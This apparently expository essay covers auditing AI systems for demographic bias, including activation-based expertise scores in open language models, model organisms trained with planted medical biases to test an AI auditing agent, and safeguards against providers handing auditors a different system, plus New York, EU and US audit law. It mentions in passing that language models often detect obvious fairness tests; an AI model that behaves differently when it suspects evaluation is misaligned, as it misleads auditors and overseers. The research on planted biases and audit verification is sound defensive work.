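Access to a model's internals adds little when an auditor only wants to measure a gap in decisions between groups. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small models with different gaps between two groups, then trained neural networks to estimate each gap from between 4 and 100 queries. When these networks were large enough, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, whereas seeing the model's internals reduced it by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between average outputs, which the auditor can already see. The models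 had only five inputs, but the reasoning applies to larger models.

Internals matter more when the auditor suspects a difference that the outputs don't reveal. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for one in three open models, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They first recorded the models' activations for statements by experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and for statements by beginners. Subtracting the beginners' average from the experts' gives a direction e, which they used to score any new prompt:

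E = h · e / ‖e‖

Here h is the list of activations at the end of the prompt, and E measures how far they lie in the expert direction. Suppose there were only two activations, averaging (3, 1) for experts and (1, 1) for beginners. Then e is (2, 0), and a prompt with activations (2.5, 4) scores 2.5. The second activation doesn't affect the score because its average was the same for experts and beginners.

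The researchers had GPT-5 write 100 questions for each of 20 professions, then added a phrase such as "For reference, I'm a woman". As one would hope, the score was higher for adults than for children, and usually higher for people who said they worked in a relevant profession. But it also changed with race, gender and income, in ways that didn't follow one stereotype. Gemma-2-2B scored White and Black users higher than Hispanic and Asian ones, while Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users.

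The reading level of the answers, calculated from sentence length and word difficulty, hardly changed with race or gender. It did change with income in all three models, so an ordinary audit of the answers could have found that difference.

They then gave the models 111 résumés for an IT job under names that signalled race and sex. Hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups. But when they pushed the activations of Gemma-2-2B in the expert direction, its hiring rate rose from 49.6% to 74.6%, and when they pushed the other way, it fell to 24.8%. The direction can therefore influence decisions, at least when the push is strong.

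### Whether a hidden difference is a bias

Fuentes and Mueller define bias as a mechanism in which an irrelevant attribute informs a model's internal reasoning about a person's abilities, even if no answer changes. Their best argument is that an audit tests only a small share of the situations in which a model will be used. Other researchers have shown that unusual prompts or further training can bring back behaviour that developers had trained a model not to show. An internal difference could start to affect the model's answers in the same way.

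The opposing view is that discrimination requires someone to be treated worse, and the experiment found no sign of that by race or gender. The artificial intervention may also have been much stronger than the effect of a phrase like "I'm a woman", in which case the result is weak evidence of what that phrase does. In Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so the score doesn't seem to measure what that model normally bases its decisions on.

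Fuentes and Mueller treat income as irrelevant to expertise when profession and education are held constant, but some of their prompts mentioned neither. A person with a high income who asks about surgery is more likely to be a surgeon, so a higher score could be a reasonable guess. When the prompts did state a profession, the differences shrank in two of the models, though often not in Gemma-2-9B. Still, judging an individual by a group's average is much of what people object to in discrimination, even when the average is accurate.

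The hiring test was too small to be conclusive. If each group had 111 résumés and a hiring rate near 50%, a simple comparison between groups could reliably detect only gaps of about 19 percentage points or more. Comparing the same résumé under different names would detect smaller gaps, but could still miss one large enough to matter.

An auditor who finds a difference in the model's internals should not describe it as unequal treatment until someone links it to the model's decisions. The difference is a good reason to run a larger test of those decisions. The auditor should also add a detail to the prompts that is as irrelevant as the demographic one, such as "I'm left-handed", to measure how much any change of wording moves the score.

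### Testing the auditor

An auditor who inspects a model's internals can misread them, and with an ordinary model nobody knows the actual biases to check the findings against. Researchers can test the auditor by training models with a known bias and seeing whether the auditor finds it, much as others planted disparities in a correspondence test.

In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B to show a demographic bias when answering medical questions. The models learned to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, to choose aggressive treatment for young patients, or to choose low doses for Asian patients. They kept a model only if it usually gave the biased answer when the question mentioned the relevant attribute and seldom did otherwise. For the race bias, this meant at least 60% of the time when the attribute was mentioned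 and at most 30% when it wasn't. This left 163 models, each with one bias.

The auditor was an AI agent. It was told that the model might be biased, but not how. It was given ten of the model's answers and could then question the model for up to 15 turns. Another language model scored its conclusion from 1 to 5 against the true description of the bias. The researchers made sure that the biased answers among the ten were wrong no more often than the others, so the agent couldn't find the bias just by looking at the mistakes.

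| Planted bias | Models | Biased answers whose written reasoning openly used the attribute | Difficulty for the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 61 | 79% | Easiest |
| Gender | 59 | 44% | Middle |
| Age | 43 | 9% | Hardest |

The third column probably explains much of the fourth. The agent could read the models' step-by-step reasoning, where a bias is easy to spot if a model writes that a patient's Asian ancestry calls for a smaller dose. Auditors who rely on written reasoning may miss biases that don't appear in it.

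An internal tool that helps an auditor find one kind of bias can make it worse at finding another. The agent had three tools, which translated activations into related words, listed the concepts active in the model, and pushed the model towards honesty. All three improved the agent's scores on race, but the honesty tool lowered its scores on age by 0.21 points on average. In one case, the honesty tool made a model mention lithium, a drug that wasn't in the question. The agent then pursued an imaginary link between bipolar disorder and lithium, and never tested age.

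These scores don't give a false alarm rate, because every model in the audit had a planted bias. An agent that always suspected bias would never have been wrong, so a fair test needs unbiased models too. The ten starting answers also included three where the bias was present, a hint that a real auditor wouldn't get. On the other hand, the agent used only about three of its 15 turns when it had no internal tools, so a more persistent one might have found more. The set of 163 models is also less varied than it looks, since 58 of them are blends of a biased model with the original Llama.

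### Checking that the audited system is the one in use

An organisation can give an auditor a different system from the one it uses, whether deliberately or by mistake. Several safeguards exist, but each covers only part of the problem.

The simplest way to check that a system behaves the same under audit as it does for customers is unannounced sampling. The auditor submits cases as an ordinary customer would, then submits them again during the formal audit and compares the answers. This requires a service that the public can use, which rules out most software for hiring or welfare decisions. The cases also have to look ordinary, because language models often detect obvious fairness tests.

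In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) propose a version for audits that the provider knows about. The provider records its model's answers to a large set of cases, and the auditor secretly picks a random sample of them. An encryption method called *private information retrieval* lets the auditor fetch each answer without the provider learning which one it was. Fetching an answer from a gigabyte of data takes about an eighth of a second.

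The auditor also includes some check cases whose correct answers it already has. If the provider altered a share a of its answers, and each of k check cases has a chance q of going unrecognised, the chance of catching at least one alteration is

1 − (1 − q × a)^k

With 5% of answers altered and q at 0.8, an auditor would catch the provider 18% of the time with five check cases, 56% with 20, and 87% with 50. In the researchers' calculations on three datasets, hiding the sample often roughly doubled the chance of detection. The real improvement may be smaller, because they used a cautious formula for how many answers a provider would have to alter. The method also did badly when one group was small. When a group made up 8% of the cases, detection remained unlikely even with 50 check cases.

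Internal access helps more in checking whether an answer really belongs to the case the auditor sent than in measuring a gap. In a separate experiment by Goyal and colleagues, a detector making this check did no better than guessing when it had only the model's yes-or-no answers. Each further layer of internals generally improved the detector, although its average result was still far from perfect.

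Another safeguard is a log of real decisions. The auditor can run a sample of the logged cases through the model supplied for the audit and compare the results with the logged decisions. Small differences may be due to chance if the model's answers are partly random. The larger difficulty is that the organisation keeps the log, so the auditor needs some assurance that it is complete.

Cryptography can provide part of that assurance. The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a kind of digital seal that fixes the model or data without revealing it. It can then supply a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets the auditor verify a calculation on the sealed material without seeing that material. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes a system called OATH that extends this to live use. Customers help send the auditor commitments to their queries and the answers they received,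 and the auditor can later verify that the answers came from the certified model.

The method is already fast enough for a simple measure. *ZK-SR117* (2026) proved the gap in a lending model's decisions on 32,768 real US mortgage applications, in 32 batches that took less than four seconds each. The result was within 0.29 percentage points of the true gap. The paper only proposes its random sampling protocol, which is meant to stop banks from choosing favourable records, and its proofs for other parts of bank supervision.

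All these proofs need the provider's cooperation. Some auditors use secure hardware instead, but they have to trust its manufacturer. A proof covers only the data it was run on, so if the provider chose the test cases, a small gap may be weak evidence of how the model treats real customers. It also doesn't check whether the model's target is sensible, which was the problem with the health-care algorithm that predicted cost.

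## Audits required by law and what they have achieved

A company that expects a bad result has little reason to allow an audit, so some governments have made audits compulsory. New York City was the first to require them for commercial software. Its Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since 5 July 2023, bars employers from using certain hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year.

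### What New York's law requires

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the details. The employer or employment agency that uses the tool must have it audited. The vendor that built the tool has no such duty, but it may commission an audit and share it with customers. The auditor must not have helped to build, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial stake in either. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and give applicants ten business days' notice before using the tool.

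The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. A tool meets this test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. One employer could therefore need an audit while another using the same software does not, depending on how much weight each gives the score.

If the tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic groups, and for the 14 combinations of the two. If it gives scores, the auditor turns them into rates by counting how many people in each group scored above the median of the whole sample:

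scoring rate = members of the group who scored above the overall median / all members of the group

The impact ratio then uses these scoring rates in place of selection rates. This can hide a large gap, because few employers interview half their applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 4/16, or 0.25.

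The rules cover only race and sex, not age, disability or any other attribute. An auditor may omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must publish the group's size and rate. DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), forbids auditors to estimate anyone's race or sex, which rules out methods such as BISG. If an employer has too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead. DCWP has not defined statistical significance or set any standard for test data.

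The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.3 can publish the result and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

### Working through a published table

DCWP's rules include an example of an audit of a résumé-screening tool, with illustrative figures:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
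| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50.0% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 616 | 302 | 49.0% | 0.95 |
| Two or more races | 213 | 96 | 45.1% | 0.87 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 41 | 18 | 43.9% | 0.85 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 119 | 52 | 43.7% | 0.85 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |

Every ratio is above 0.8, but the gap between White and Black applicants is probably not due to chance. A two-proportion test gives z = 2.6 and a p-value of about 0.009. The rules don't require such a test, so readers would have to run their own.

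When the example divides the same applicants by both race and sex, only one ratio falls below 0.8. The tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. The 2% rule would let the auditor omit that ratio, which is reasonable because selecting one more woman would have raised it to 0.90.

The 250 applicants of unknown race or sex are a bigger problem. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, who studied real audits under the law in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), suggest calculating how far such people could move each result. If all of them belonged to one group, that group's selection rate would lie between

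selected / (applicants + unknown) and (selected + unknown) / (applicants + unknown)

For Black applicants the limits are 170/640 and 420/640, so the impact ratio could be from 0.51 to 1.27. This range rests on the extreme assumption that every applicant of unknown race is Black. If those applicants had the same racial mix as the rest, about 38 would be Black, and the ratio would lie between 0.77 and 0.94. That range still includes 0.8, so the published ratio of 0.84 isn't enough to tell whether the tool meets the four-fifths rule.

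### What employers posted

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports in the autumn of 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted a report.

The 95% of employers with no report did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no report may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool isn't covered, or may have kept its audit private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. They also wrote to employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One company used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs.

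The reports contained 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8. Employers with bad results may simply not have published them. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This is hearsay, but employers have a clear incentive to withhold bad results. The fine for a single violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help someone bring a much larger discrimination claim.

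Gerchick and colleagues found 116 audits, in 44 reports, published between July 2023 and early November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This percentage is not directly comparable with the earlier nine in 386 (2.3%), because it counts audits rather than ratios, and a full audit has about 20 ratios that could fall below 0.8. If each had a 2.3% chance of doing so, more than a third of audits would include at least one. The later sample still seems to contain more low ratios, but the difference is smaller than the two figures suggest.

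Missing data made most of the results uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the unknown applicants could belong to any one group, compared with 28% if the unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the others.

Some audits had little connection with the tool they were supposed to test. About 16% of the reports used test data, and in one case the auditor generated applicants' scores at random, so the results didn't measure the hiring software. Reports based on real records often pooled data from several employers, so a reader couldn't tell how much came from the employer that posted the report. In one such report, which Pfizer posted, HireVue (2023) warns that readers can't calculate the combined impact ratios from the combined selection rates beside them.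 Averaging ratios across employers could explain this and would avoid some of the errors of pooling, but readers couldn't check the result from the table.

### What the State Comptroller found

In December 2025, the State Comptroller, New York's chief financial auditor, published a review of DCWP's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among 32 companies, where DCWP had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

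DCWP had particular trouble when an employer neither disclosed its use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). DCWP relied on complaints to find these employers, the ones it most needed to reach, but applicants who don't know that software screened them have no reason to file a complaint.

The city promised improvements. DCWP has since gained money and staff, and its commissioner, Sam Levine, has made enforcement more aggressive across the agency, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The city council has also ordered a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

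Employers still leave open whether the law covers them. PwC's *Independent bias audit* (2026), completed in May, reserves the right to argue that the company's tool falls outside the law. BABL AI's *Harver Platform 2025 Bias Audit* (2025), on software from the company that owns pymetrics, takes no position on whether the law covers that model. Tougher enforcement will have limited effect if employers can respond by changing how they describe the weight they give a score.

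### The European Union's AI Act

Unlike New York's law, the EU's AI Act puts the main duty on the company that develops a system and covers the data used to train it. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems, which include most hiring software, to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could harm people's safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. But the Act does not require them to publish impact ratios, and providers of hiring software assess their own compliance, so outsiders may learn less from it than from a New York audit summary.

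EU privacy law restricts the use of data on race, religion and health, which it treats as "special categories" of personal data. Sex and age are not special categories, so a provider can use them under the ordinary rules. The AI Act makes an exception for bias checks. The exception was part of Article 10 until July 2026, when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved it to a new Article 4a.

Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act*, a provider may use such data only "to the extent strictly necessary", and only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. Zaccour and colleagues' finding that synthetic records hid racial gaps gives providers a good argument that synthetic data is not enough. The new regulation keeps the original exception's requirements that providers restrict access, keep the data from other parties, delete it once they have corrected the bias, and record why they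 needed it. The ban on sharing protects the people in the data but makes independent checking harder.

The amendment widens the exception to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems. It gives the example of software that scores applications for public permits, which can shut some groups out of public services. National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities had asked in January 2026 for a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards.

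The duties have not yet taken effect. The same regulation postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for hiring, credit and the Act's other listed uses, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. High-risk AI in certain products covered by EU safety laws has until August 2028. The regulation's stated reason is that technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and argues that the postponement only gives the EU more time. Europe therefore has no compliance record to compare with New York's, and won't have one before 2028.

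### US law in December 2026

The US federal government is retreating from adverse impact as a legal standard. In June 2026, after the 2025 executive order and the EEOC's move to rescind its hiring guidelines, a federal memo argued that enforcing the standard contradicts Title VII, the main US law against job discrimination. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports the memo. Federal agencies can decline to bring adverse-impact cases, but workers can still sue because Congress wrote these claims into Title VII in 1991.

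Since October 2025, California's rules have explicitly applied the state's discrimination law to automated hiring tools. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years, and evidence that they tested for bias, or failed to, can count in a dispute. A Connecticut law that took effect in October 2026 bars employers from defending a discrimination claim by blaming AI, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

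Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. The original version required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and required most users to assess their systems every year. Lawmakers postponed it in 2025, before any of those duties applied.

The most closely watched court case is *Mobley v. Workday*, in which job applicants accuse the software vendor Workday of discriminating by race, sex, age and disability. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed applicants to bring an age claim together, and more than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss the claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

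On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age group and refuse the wider class actions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues in its filings that it is only a vendor and "made none of the decisions they challenge". It also argues that two different companies built the three disputed features, using different training data, and that each customer decides whether and how to use them. Mills gives the hearing date as 9 March 2027.

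The dispute is partly about the unit of analysis. If every employer sets up the software differently, a single ratio for all of them could be badly misleading. But a shared model could produce the same gap at many employers, as some pymetrics models may have done. The court would need individual records to tell which happened. A Local Law 144 summary wouldn't help much, since it contains only totals and leaves out age.

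### Arguments over compulsory audits

Supporters argue that compulsory audits create evidence and pressure. The law has certainly produced some evidence, including the 116 audits that Gerchick and colleagues criticised. It has also created work for auditors, some of whom go beyond the minimum. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2026), on an AI interviewer made by Eightfold, for example, covers governance and risk assessment as well as impact ratios.

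The case that audits reduce bias through public pressure is weaker. Error rates in commercial face analysis fell after *Gender Shades* named the companies, but those companies could not choose whether their results appeared. New York's law relies partly on applicants reading the audits and avoiding biased employers. The students in Wright and colleagues' study often could not find the reports, and none of the reports explained enough to help an applicant decide. The researchers conclude that nobody can tell whether the law has reduced discrimination.

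Critics also say these audits certify very little. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though most applicants' demographic data were missing, and a vendor wrote that its audit ensured its features were free of any bias. Gerchick and colleagues think better rules could fix much of this. They recommend a public register of audits, calculations that account for missing data, and ratios at the cut-offs employers actually use. They also recommend that employers be required to register an audit before using a tool.

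That last proposal would help with undisclosed tools, but it wouldn't stop an employer from deciding that its own tool is exempt. The city could require employers that claim an exemption to file a written explanation of how they use the score, and DCWP could check whether it was true. Some employers would probably complain about the paperwork, since the requirement would also apply to firms whose tools have little influence.

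Another criticism is that audits of impact ratios don't examine whether the system itself is valid. One example in DCWP's rules is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". The auditor has to compare the scores by race and sex, but doesn't have to check whether culture fit means anything or helps anyone do the job. Ragnedda and Ruiu make the same point about audits in general. Defenders of narrow audits can reply that US discrimination law already covers whether a test is related to the job, but that question usually arises only after someone has sued and shown an adverse impact, and a tool that is equally useless for every group would never reach that stage.

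Others object that adverse-impact standards push employers towards quotas. The 2025 executive order claimed that the threat of liability all but forces businesses to balance their workforces by race. Justice Antonin Scalia had argued in a 2009 Supreme Court case that such rules make employers look at racial outcomes and act on them. The pressure is real, since Pymetrics constrained its models to keep their impact ratios acceptable, and Wright and colleagues note that employers and developers have strong incentives to aim for a ratio of 0.8.

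The usual reply is that the law doesn't demand equal results. An employer can keep a test with a low ratio by showing that the job requires it, and since 1991 federal law has forbidden employers to adjust test scores or cut-offs by race. An employer can also narrow a gap without considering any applicant's race, by dropping a question unrelated to the job or by choosing a better target for the model to predict, as the maker of the health-care algorithm did.

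This reply works when another test picks good workers equally well. If every accurate test leaves a gap, an employer that fears a lawsuit may still choose a less accurate test to get a better ratio. New York's law sets no minimum ratio, but employers still have that incentive because anyone who sues can use the published figures.
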